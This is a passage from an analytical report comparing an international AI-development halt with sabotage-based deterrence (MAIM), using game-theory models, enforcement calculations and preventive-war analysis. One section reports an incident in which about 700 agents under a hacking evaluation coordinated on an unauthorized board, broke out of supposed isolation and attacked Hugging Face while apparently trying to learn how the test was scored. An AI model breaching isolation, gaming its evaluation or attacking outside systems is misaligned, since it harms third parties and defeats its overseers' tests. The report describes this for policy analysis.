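In a trust dilemma, a state's choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman use illustrative payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, a state does at least as well by holding back when 10p is at least 2p + (1 − p), which means p must be at least 1/9, or about 11 percent. With the trust-dilemma payoffs in the table above, p must be at least 1/3. These thresholds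 are no more reliable than the invented payoffs behind them, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think inspections need not be perfect. The worse a race looks compared with a halt, the less confidence a state needs in its rival. Katzke and Futerman even say that governments that understood the danger might need no formal enforcement. That would require every government that could build superintelligence to rank the outcomes the same way.

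### When the danger outweighs the prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) calculates when the order of the payoffs changes. It models two equal countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated path to AGI. The country that arrives first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for catastrophic risks such as losing control.

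When both countries choose the same path, each has an even chance of arriving first. A country on the normal path still has some chance, r, of beating a rival that accelerates. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − r, and it pays if

(0.5 − r)(A − B) > c.

In that case the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than the left side, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, but mutual racing remains one too. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and the slower country has a 30 percent chance of winning. Mutual restraint can then hold once the shared cost exceeds 0.2 × 8, or 1.6.

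Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if careful development brings good returns in the meantime, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. If governments came to believe that AGI was close, the interim returns would matter less and the final prize more, which is a reason to agree on a halt early. But a country that follows the careful path still builds AGI, only more slowly, so that path is not itself a halt.

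### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a moratorium directly. Their paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and four variables determine which choice pays:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. At zero, the states are evenly matched.
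- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the winner takes everything and the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so C = 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what building superintelligence would take. When it is low, a small lead or a burst of speed almost decides the race.

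Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. The 15 percent is their judgment based on differing results from surveys of AI researchers, including the 2023 survey of people who publish at top AI conferences. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, but an older survey put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 percent.

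The possible equilibria define four "worlds."

| World | Stable outcome | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe looks too costly for racing to be worthwhile |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each state wants to pause, but only if its rival does |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival's victory outweighs fear of catastrophe |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader can afford caution, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |

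The paper's appendix gives the boundaries between them. With the 15 percent risk, a state does better to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

It does better to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85 W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1.

P is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and B = 0.15/σ is the speed advantage a state gains by neglecting safety. The thresholds below are calculated from the formulas for evenly matched states, where P is one half.

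| Conditions | C needed for a mutual pause to hold | C needed to pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Smaller advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.81 | 5.91 |

Under the conditions in the top row, both states race if C is below 1.59. Between 1.59 and 8.86 they are in the Trust world, where either racing or pausing can last, and above 8.86 each would pause whatever the other did. A pause is easier when states are less certain how to build superintelligence or when the winner's prize is smaller. It is harder when the risk of catastrophe is lower. If racing carried a 5 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 15, the threshold below which both states race would rise from 1.59 to 2.93.

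A large lead creates a different problem, because the leader may be willing to pause when the laggard is not. Suppose Δ is 0.2 and uncertainty is low, so the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader then prefers to pause, even against a racing rival, once C reaches 1.35. The laggard joins the pause only once C reaches 3.56, because it gains most from cutting corners. Between those values the leader pauses while the laggard races, an outcome called Subversion. A halt therefore has to satisfy the laggard, which may fear catastrophe much less than it fears staying behind.

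Whether thresholds such as 1.59 are high depends on how leaders compare extinction with defeat. In the winner-takes-all case, defeat by a rival who keeps control counts as zero, so C measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than defeat. Most people would probably consider extinction far worse, but the American government in Katzke and Futerman's example considers the two equally bad. Its C is therefore zero, and in this model it would race.

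Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that several countries then founded. This evidence shows growing concern, but the polls are American, and a government gives up far less by founding an institute than by leaving a race. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the paper, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven says that whether the conditions for a moratorium are met today is a separate question.

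Roussel and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. States choose only once, though a real race would give them many chances to reconsider. The model has only two states, and the researchers expect that adding more would make pausing worthwhile in fewer scenarios. Both states know how large the gap between them is and agree on the cost of a catastrophe. Neither can choose to continue with more safety work. Each state acts as a single rational agent, with no elections or rival factions, and the race ends as soon as one succeeds. The researchers also treat self-interest as necessary for a moratorium but not sufficient, since states might want one and still be unable to verify it.

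### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, a worse catastrophe does not make a state any less willing to race.

Tan compares the state that deploys AGI first, the leader, with the state that comes second, the follower. The prize is worth V, and the leader pays a development cost I. The AGI is safe with probability π, and otherwise both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. If the follower receives a share S of the prize, the payoffs are

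Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

Suppose the AGI is safe with probability 0.85, the winner takes everything, development costs 1, the prize is worth 2 and a disaster means a loss of 100 (illustrative numbers, not Tan's). The leader's expected payoff is 1.7 − 15 − 1 = −14.3, and the follower's is −15. Leading is slightly less bad, so a rational state deploys even though both states would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region." A worse disaster widens the region, because more of the deployments that states would choose anyway become worse than doing nothing.

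A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If the American AGI had an 85 percent chance of being safe and the Chinese one 75 percent, leading would reduce America's expected loss from disaster by a tenth of D, so the more Washington feared a catastrophe, the faster it would want to go. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would shock governments into restraint, unless the disaster led them to change the rewards for racing.

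Tan's result depends on his assumption that the follower waits while the leader deploys, so waiting does not make the world safer. His comparison leaves out the option in which neither state deploys, which would give each state roughly zero in the numerical example, much better than −14.3. Roussel and colleagues include that option, and in their model two pausing states face no risk of catastrophe. Even a state that pauses alone can reduce the danger, because it might still win and would then build a safe system. C matters in their model because a state's own restraint changes the chance of disaster.

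Tan explains his difference from Abraham and colleagues in similar terms, saying that they study countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas he studies a race already under way. Abraham and colleagues' formulas support this. If the rival is already accelerating, a country bears the cost c whether it accelerates or not, so c does not affect its decision, just as D does not in Tan's model.

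Which model fits depends partly on whether a race has begun. In 2025 *Against racing to AGI* argued that it had not, because governments invested little in frontier AI and developers published many of their models. But a race may be reversible even after it has begun. Tan himself argues that if reliable monitoring showed a rival to be far from AGI, a state could stop worrying about preemption and again give the risk of disaster its proper weight. He considers voluntary pause agreements unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. A verified halt would do more, because a state that waited could expect its rival to wait too instead of gambling.

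Tan also warns that monitoring could backfire near the end of a race. If a lagging state learned that its rival was about to succeed, it might deploy an unsafe system in self-defense. He proposes that states deposit money in advance, which they would lose if they deployed an unsafe system, and that they share the benefits of success. If the split were equal, a state would gain nothing by being first. MIRI's draft and *Superintelligence Strategy* both allow for sharing the benefits eventually, but this would discourage racing only if governments believed that the winner would share.

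### How enforcement changes the sum

Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. *Against racing to AGI* gives enforcement a larger role, because penalties make cheating less attractive while verification only reveals it. A simple calculation, not taken from these papers, shows how strong the penalties would have to be.

Suppose two states keep a halt, which gives each of them 0. One considers breaking it. If nobody stops the attempt, the state wins safely with probability 1 − x and receives 1, or causes a catastrophe with probability x and receives −C. Other states stop the attempt with probability q, and the violator then loses k, which covers its wasted investment, wrecked datacenters, sanctions and any other penalty. The halt holds if

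(1 − q)[(1 − x) − xC] ≤ qk.

The left side is what the state can expect to gain by getting away with it, and the right side is what it can expect to lose by failing.

Without enforcement, q is zero and only the fear of catastrophe restrains the state. With x at 15 percent, C must be at least 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, for the state to keep the halt. That threshold rises to 19 if the risk is 5 percent and falls to 2.33 if it is 30 percent. Barnett and Scher assume that a superintelligence built soon would be misaligned, which puts x close to 1. At that level almost any aversion to catastrophe is enough, so a government that shared their view would need little monitoring.

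The 5.67 is also much higher than the 1.59 in the model by Roussel and colleagues, although both use a 15 percent risk. In their model a pause is temporary and one of the two states eventually builds a safe superintelligence, so a mutual pause between equals is worth 0.5 to each, compared with 0 in this calculation. A state that races alone also has only an 82 percent chance of winning in their model, while here it always succeeds unless somebody stops it. A halt that offered both powers a fair chance at the benefits later would therefore be considerably easier to keep than an indefinite one.

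Enforcement can keep a halt in place even when fear alone would not. The table shows the lowest q that does so when x is 15 percent.

| Cost of catastrophe | No penalty (k = 0) | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| C = 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| C = 4 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

If a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, and failure is half as bad as victory is good, other states have to stop slightly more than half of all attempts. If failure does the violator no harm, they have to stop every one. The column for harmless failure shows the case behind Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's objection that a state which loses its project either way might as well try. Preventive sabotage therefore has to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied, even if the sabotage almost always succeeds.

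A treaty and a threat of sabotage both deter racing by raising q and k. Inspections raise q by exposing an attempt early, and sanctions raise k. A cyberattack that ruins a training run raises q, and one that also destroys the chips raises k too. A delay counts toward q only if it lasts long enough for others to prevent the project from succeeding. The inequality has to hold for both powers, using each power's own estimates. Under MIRI's draft, q could be high for a small country and much lower for the United States or China, since either can block an inspection on its own soil.

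A state whose attempt to race failed could try again. If each failure brought the same penalty and the first attempt was not worth the risk, later attempts would not be either. But another attempt could become worthwhile if other states can impose the penalty only once, because a country already under every available sanction risks little more by trying again.

### The "jackpot jinx"

An early online critique argued that MAIM has no stable equilibrium because the prize is too large, a problem it called the "jackpot jinx." In its payoff table, a state that pursues superintelligence aggressively might receive an infinite reward, while sabotage only delays or damages that state's project. Cooperation is then never the best choice, and attacking a rival looks better than cooperating.

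This argument relies too heavily on the reward being infinite. Any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite penalty, so the same reasoning would rule out a treaty or any kind of deterrence. If the worst outcome were also infinitely bad, the two could not be weighed against each other. The claim also needs rewording if payoffs are finite, because John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one equilibrium, though players may have to choose at random. The remaining objection is that the equilibrium under MAIM might be racing and sabotage instead of restraint.

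In that form it is a serious worry. The calculation above sets the value of a safe victory at 1, so a bigger prize makes k smaller. The government in the earlier example values dominance at a hundred times the cost of its project. If it lost only the project by failing, k would be 0.01, and with C at 2, others would have to stop more than 98 percent of attempts. A bigger prize also shrinks C, unless the state's fear of catastrophe grows in proportion. Advocates of MAIM can respond by proposing heavier punishment or, as Tan does, a smaller prize for coming first.

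### Racing as a second equilibrium

States might never start a halt, even one they would keep once it existed. Suppose the rival is already racing and will succeed if nobody interferes. A state that stays out cannot win and still faces a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Assuming that a second racer adds no danger, a state that joins on equal terms faces the same 15 percent chance of catastrophe but has a 42.5 percent chance of a safe victory. Without enforcement, joining is therefore better however large C is, which is Tan's result again. The same government could sensibly keep a halt or race, depending on what it expected its rival to do.

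Katzke and Futerman suggest that states could avoid racing through a conditional commitment, in which one state promises to hold back if the other does. Abraham and colleagues stress verification because a state that can prove it has stopped gives its rival a reason to stop too.

Penalties could also end a race, but they might have to be harsher than those that preserve a halt. Suppose living under a rival's superintelligence is as bad as winning is good, so it counts as −1. Joining the race then improves a state's prospects by 0.85 if nobody stops it, because it gains a 42.5 percent chance of winning and avoids a 42.5 percent chance of losing. With k at 0.5, others would have to stop at least 63 percent of such attempts to make staying out the better choice, compared with 52 percent to preserve a halt when C = 2. If they stopped 55 percent, states would do better to keep an existing halt,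 but they would also do better to stay in an existing race.

A larger C widens this range because it makes a halt easier to keep but does nothing to discourage a state whose rival is already racing. At C = 4, keeping a halt requires others to stop only a third of attempts, but ending a race still requires stopping 63 percent. Someone would also have to impose the penalties. A treaty led by the United States and China would have few effective enforcers left if both were racing, whereas under MAIM each could keep sabotaging the other.

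## Which strategy carries the greater risk of war?

Under both strategies, governments might attack a project that refused to stop, which could mean one nuclear power hacking or bombing another's datacenters.

Analysts disagree widely about how readily leaders would go to war over AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash at the low end.

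### When would a state attack to stop a rival?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, worked through three scenarios in which AGI might lead to a preventive war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and a retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables behind it:

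- The shift in power that leaders expect. The danger is greatest if they think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead.
- How well preventive action would work.
- What it would cost.
- Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway, either as war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

In another passage that Clark quotes, the RAND researchers say leaders might gamble on force if they expected to be at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them. But those leaders would also have to believe they could attack without starting a general war. That is hard to believe about the United States or China, which helps explain the low estimate.

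MAIM's advocates want AI projects to stay vulnerable. Under this framework, that raises the risk of a preventive attack, because an attack would be easier and more likely to work. The RAND researchers agree with those who want to disperse and harden datacenters.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. MAIM mainly concerns the less likely case, in which a state that is behind attacks the leader. This suggests a lower risk of war, but it is also a problem for MAIM, because a threat that states would probably not carry out is a weak deterrent. If MAIM failed, a state that reached AGI first might attack the countries about to catch up. A successful halt would avoid this danger because no state would have a monopoly to protect.

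The low estimate dates from May 2025 and concerns AGI. Leaders who expected superintelligence would have more to fear. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, on how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China. According to press coverage, the report says that in some circumstances the American government should consider preventive strikes on the datacenters behind a Chinese AGI, possibly before China had finished it. It also warns that such strikes could lead to a general war.

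Clark concludes from the RAND work that teaching policymakers how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack. This is a problem for both strategies, since neither works unless governments take superintelligence seriously. If campaigners for a halt convinced governments of the danger and negotiations then failed, those governments might be more willing to use force than they are now.

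### From sabotage to war

A government that acted on a false alarm would attack a country that had crossed no red line. In the AI Frontiers example of a Chinese chip stockpile meant for a cloud service, China would see American sabotage as unprovoked. It would have more reason to retaliate than a government caught secretly seeking dominance, and would get more sympathy abroad if it did.

Governments may also misjudge who is behind a project. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that played the board game Go better than any person. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. The Chinese government could therefore mistake a commercial project for a US government program, even if US officials hardly knew about it.

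Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attack. Leaders who agreed with him would be less likely to attack because of a false alarm, but their rivals would have less reason to fear sabotage.

Even a well-aimed attack could alarm its victim more than the attacker intended. The access needed to spoil a training run might also let the attacker steal secrets or disable military services that run in the same datacenter. A victim that discovered the intrusion would have to guess the attacker's purpose, and in a crisis it might assume the attacker meant to disable its military services.

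Rendall and colleagues warn that undiscovered sabotage could also lead to war. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had compromised its systems. It would then overestimate its strength, while the rival might be counting on its hidden access, so both could go to war expecting to win. MAIM would make this more likely because it gives each side a standing reason to prepare secret cyberattacks.

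If the victim knew who had attacked it, it would have to decide whether to retaliate. Barnett and Scher list precedents for sabotaging weapons programs, including Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear program and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. They note that most sabotage has happened in wartime, and that destroying datacenters would be a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations.

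The cyberattacks on North Korea and the Stuxnet attack on Iran took place in peacetime and did not start a war, which gives some support to Hendrycks's view that states could stay on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. However, both victims were far weaker than the United States. China could answer an American cyberattack by sabotaging an American AI project, which MAIM would leave exposed. The exchange might stop there, with both projects damaged and neither government humiliated, or it might continue, with each side regarding its own latest attack as a fair response.

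An escalation ladder is safer if states have time to climb it slowly. They might skip the lower rungs if they thought a recursion was about to succeed, or if a mild attack had already failed. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants recommended an American response to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they give officials a chance to question intelligence reports.

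Barnett and Scher suggest ways to make the escalation ladder safer. States could avoid large jumps in severity, agree in advance on how to de-escalate, and set up emergency channels. They might also show that their weapons would hit only datacenters, not cities. These measures would help prevent misunderstandings, but they would help less if a government understood its rival and thought it had only days left to stop that rival.

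Some states might have no way to escalate short of war. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, so this may be the most dangerous case. MAIM has an advantage here over a race between fortified projects, because a weaker state can still hope to stop a rival without a war as long as datacenters stay visible and vulnerable.

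### The Hugging Face intrusion

A cyberattack in July 2026 showed how long it can take to identify an attacker. Between July 11 and 13, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. The company disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20 OpenAI found that the intruders had probably been its own AI agents, according to the technical report it published in August.

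The agents had been taking a test of their hacking abilities. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward.

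OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to trace it, even though it could search its own records. A foreign government would not have had those records. If a similar attack happened during a confrontation between the United States and China, the victim might spend that week suspecting the wrong country. This is an inference, because no government treated the Hugging Face attack as an act of war, but another exercise in RAND's series supports it. In the *Infinite Potential* scenario on a "robot insurgency," participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and correct attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

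MAIM would make such a mistake more likely, since governments would expect their rivals to sabotage AI companies. Evidence that the attack came from a company's own agents could also look like a cover story. But a week is not long in diplomacy. The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days, and a government willing to wait that long would have had OpenAI's answer before it acted.

### How a halt could lead to war

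MIRI's draft and the history of arms control allow some inferences about how a halt could lead to war.

Inspections can cause conflict as well as prevent it. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days after United Nations inspectors reported that it was obstructing them. In 2003 an American-led coalition invaded, largely because it believed Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Inspectors had returned a few months earlier and found no such weapons, and searches after the invasion found no stockpiles. A false alarm can therefore start a war despite inspections if a powerful government distrusts the inspectors' findings.

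In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet government denied it for years, admitted it in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. Neither side seriously considered war. But a hidden datacenter might give a country world dominance within months, which one radar could not have done. If China vetoed an inspection of a suspected site on its own soil, as MIRI's draft appears to allow, the United States would have to decide how to respond on incomplete evidence and perhaps in a hurry.

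A halt could also collapse into a race to build superintelligence. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, one of the precedents for MIRI's draft. The treaty's limits on warships lapsed at the end of 1936, and the naval powers began to build more of them. Japan attacked the United States five years later, mainly over China and access to oil, but its naval planners also knew that American shipyards would soon outbuild Japan's, which was a reason to fight sooner.

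The race after a failed AI halt could be much shorter, because MIRI's plan leaves the chips intact. Each power might think it had a few months to win or to stop the other. Each would at least start with a good idea of how many chips the other had, because inspectors would have been counting them. That might prevent some miscalculations, but the inspections would also reveal where the chips were, which would make them easier to attack.

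The halt's enforcers might also use force against a violator or a country that never joined. As long as the United States and China agreed, the target would usually be much weaker and could not expect either country to defend it. The danger of a world war would then be much lower than under MAIM, where the obvious targets belong to those two powers. The danger would rise sharply if the target were Russia or another nuclear power. If the United States or China were the violator, force would be as dangerous as it is at the top of MAIM's escalation ladder.

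### Which dangers would a halt remove?

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to other worries about escalation as they do to the worry about poor visibility, by blaming the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They even say that escalation between rational states is unavoidable unless governments introduce cooperative measures. That claim is much more pessimistic than the RAND estimate, and it leaves room for a halt, which is a cooperative measure.

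Their reply is persuasive about some of the dangers that Rendall and colleagues attribute to a race. As armies automate, leaders have less time to make decisions in a crisis, and weaker nuclear powers may be tempted to let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Sabotage does not cause this problem, and a halt would not solve it, because MIRI's draft lets countries keep the models they already have and their armies could keep finding uses for them.

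AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may each conclude that they are stronger. Inspections under a halt would help, though mostly with counting chips. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, because so many advanced chips are made there. A halt would make those chips less important to the balance of power, but the dispute over Taiwan's status is much older than the AI race.

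A halt would postpone the dangers of AGI, but also its possible benefits for peace. AGI might help prevent war by monitoring arms control agreements or by making leaders less likely to misjudge one another.

The table compares MAIM with a halt that both powers keep. The entries are inferences from the arguments and cases above.

| Danger | Under MAIM | Under a halt that both powers keep |
|---|---|---|
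| A harmless project looks like a bid for dominance | A rival may sabotage it on poor evidence | Inspectors can usually check first |
| A victim misreads sabotage or retaliates | A constant danger between the two powers | Mostly limited to enforcement against other countries |
| A government skips the lower rungs of the ladder | Likely if a recursion is moving fast | Less likely, because most violations start further from superintelligence |
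| A weaker state starts a preventive war | Possible if it loses hope of sabotage | Unlikely, because nobody is pulling ahead |
| Armies automate and leaders have less time | Remains | Remains |
| Nobody knows who launched an AI cyberattack | Remains, and governments expect sabotage | Remains while capable agents stay in use |

The first four dangers depend on somebody appearing to approach superintelligence, so a halt would greatly reduce them for as long as it lasted. MAIM did not create these dangers, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, but it leaves them in place and aims to manage them.

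### Barnett and Scher's ratings

Besides a halt and threats of sabotage, Barnett and Scher rated two other possible futures: a "light-touch" world, in which companies develop AI with little government interference, and an American national project that races to superintelligence.

| Future | Risk of war | Risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low |
| Threat of sabotage | High | Medium |
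| Light touch | Medium | High |
| American national project | High | High |

Barnett and Scher consider the light-touch world similar to today's, so by their ratings, a government that adopted deterrence by sabotage would lower the risk of losing control of AI but raise the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would lower both risks, because they expect states to sabotage one another anyway and want MAIM to make that sabotage more orderly. The disagreement is largely about whether states would sabotage one another without MAIM.

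Barnett and Scher, who favor a halt and call the other three futures reckless and dangerous, say their ratings follow mainly from their general descriptions of each future. They describe a halt as something the world has already agreed to, so war naturally looks unlikely. They also note that deterrence by sabotage would be more stable if states allowed more monitoring and dismantled some of their datacenters, and that it would then resemble their own plan. A mature version of MAIM might therefore deserve a lower risk rating than "high."

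A government choosing a strategy has to consider the chance that a halt will fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of war is 1 percent under a halt that lasts, 5 percent under MAIM and 10 percent in the race that follows a failed halt. If f is the chance that the halt fails, trying for one carries a (1 + 9f) percent risk of war. This is lower than MAIM's risk as long as f is below 4/9, or about 44 percent. If the race after a failed halt were no more dangerous than MAIM, a halt would be worth trying however likely it was to fail. If the race carried a 20 percent risk of war, the chance of failure would have to be below about 21 percent.

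A halt might also have to last much longer than MAIM, and a small yearly risk adds up. At 0.5 percent a year, the risk of war over a 20-year halt is about 9.5 percent, almost the same as the risk over five years of MAIM at 2 percent a year. But if MAIM were followed by 15 years under a regime as safe as the halt, the risk over the full 20 years would be about 16 percent.

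## Which strategy needs less trust between rivals?

A halt requires an agreement before it can begin, and rival powers rarely agree to anything that depends on each other's good faith. MAIM requires no agreement, so it appears better suited to governments that distrust each other, although a state that doesn't rely on its rival's promises may still have to take other things on trust.

A party to a negotiated halt may have to believe that its rival is following the rules and that somebody would detect a violation. It may also have to believe that others will leave it alone as long as it complies, and that whoever punishes violations judges them fairly.

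### Inspectors, spies and the rival's word

A state that joins a halt stops advancing at once, so a rival that secretly continued could overtake it. Scher and colleagues want governments to verify compliance rather than rely on trust. They write that the parties must be able to do this "to their satisfaction," so the United States and China would each run their own checks.

MAIM requires less trust between rivals than a negotiated halt because it doesn't depend on either side keeping a promise. Each state must still believe that its rival's leaders fear sabotage enough to hold back, and it must rely more on its own intelligence agencies to notice if they don't.

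A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how far inspections can take the place of trust. Suppose a government thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its rival will cheat on a halt. Inspections catch four cheats out of five within a year and never accuse an honest state. If a year passes and the inspectors find nothing, the government's confidence that its rival is honest should rise from 20 percent to

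0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2),

or about 56 percent. With spies who catch only three cheats in ten, it would rise to 26 percent. In the trust dilemma from *Against racing to AGI*, a state needs to be at least one-third sure of its rival before holding back makes sense. In this example the inspections make restraint reasonable and the spies do not.

A second year without a discovery would raise the government's confidence to 86 percent if each year were an independent test. The years probably wouldn't be independent, because inspectors who miss a datacenter once are likely to miss it again. The government also has to limit its own AI development during the first year, before it has any inspection results. Under MIRI's staged plan, the two countries would test their verification methods on each other before either accepted a limit, so the first step would require less trust.

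### Why a threat needs a promise

One government can start MAIM alone, because it can spy on a rival, prepare cyberattacks and announce what would provoke them without anyone's permission. This is an advantage over a halt for governments that cannot agree.

A threat works only if its target believes it will be safe if it complies. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to shoot anyone who takes another step deters people only if they think they won't be shot for standing still. Under MAIM, a state that holds back still has datacenters its rival can attack. It has to believe that the rival will attack them only to stop a bid for dominance, and not to slow it down while the rival's own project moves ahead.

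A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project would struggle to convince the rival that it was acting out of fear rather than ambition, because it would attack the same target either way. The best evidence of its motive would be whether it was also restraining its own AI research. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis described, the American and Chinese sides sabotaged each other and both kept advancing, so each had good reason to think the other was trying to win. A government that wanted its assurance to be believed would have to let others inspect its laboratories, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would then need some of the openness that a halt needs.

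An assurance from one rival also offers little protection if there are several. If American hackers can reach a datacenter, Russian hackers probably can too. If Washington promised to spare Chinese projects that stayed below the red line, the promise would not bind Moscow, which might draw the line somewhere else.

Mutual assured destruction required the United States and the Soviet Union to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles. In 1972, rather than rely on trust alone, they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses. It lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew. If mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) followed the same course, it would begin without an agreement but later need one to keep datacenters vulnerable to sabotage.

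States that agree to a halt need assurance too, and past arms agreements give them reason to doubt it. Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was complying, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions.

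During a halt, the United States and China would be safer than Libya or Iran because each would keep its nuclear weapons and AI chips, so complying would not leave either defenseless. Smaller members would have less protection if the two powers turned on them.

### Who judges a violation?

Under MAIM, a state's rival decides whether the state's project has crossed the red line, and that rival gains if the project fails. The state can protect itself only by staying so far from the line that even a hostile observer would see nothing to attack, which may mean giving up a lot of harmless research.

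MIRI's draft also lacks an impartial judge between the two powers. Its Executive Council acts by consensus, so the United States and China can each block any ruling against themselves, whether biased or fair. Countries outside the Council have to trust it most, because the two governments policing them would also be the leaders in AI, with an interest in keeping everyone else behind.

Officials from a neutral body would not entirely solve the problem. In the 1990s Iraq complained that United Nations weapons inspectors were spying for the United States. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspection teams as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had also been obstructing the inspectors, so both sides had reason to distrust each other.

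### The circularity charge

Inspections would help with most of these problems, and MAIM's advocates expect threats of sabotage to make rivals accept them. Abecassis objects, in his essay for MIRI, that this is circular because the threat already depends on the transparency it is supposed to produce.

He adds that anything a state learned this way would need "the utmost scrutiny." A government that opens a datacenter under threat has a strong incentive to prepare the site first and show visitors only what will satisfy them.

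Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to a reply from MAIM's side when they describe a gradual start, with spying first and verification later. The history of arms control partly supports this idea. American satellites began photographing Soviet missile sites in 1960. The arms agreements of 1972 relied on such satellites and forbade either side to interfere with them. Extensive on-site inspections came only with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. So spying did lead to inspections, but it took 27 years, and a satellite can count missile silos much more easily than it can detect an AI system doing research.

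A state might also ask for inspections to protect itself. If rivals may attack whatever looks suspicious, the owner of a harmless datacenter has a reason to show that it is harmless. As more owners did so, those that still refused would look more suspicious and face more pressure. This process could begin without any government having to prove that a rival had crossed a red line.

But states with no banned program sometimes refuse inspections, even though refusing makes them look dangerous. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. A government might likewise refuse to open an ordinary datacenter to protect military secrets, or to keep a rival from learning how to attack the site.

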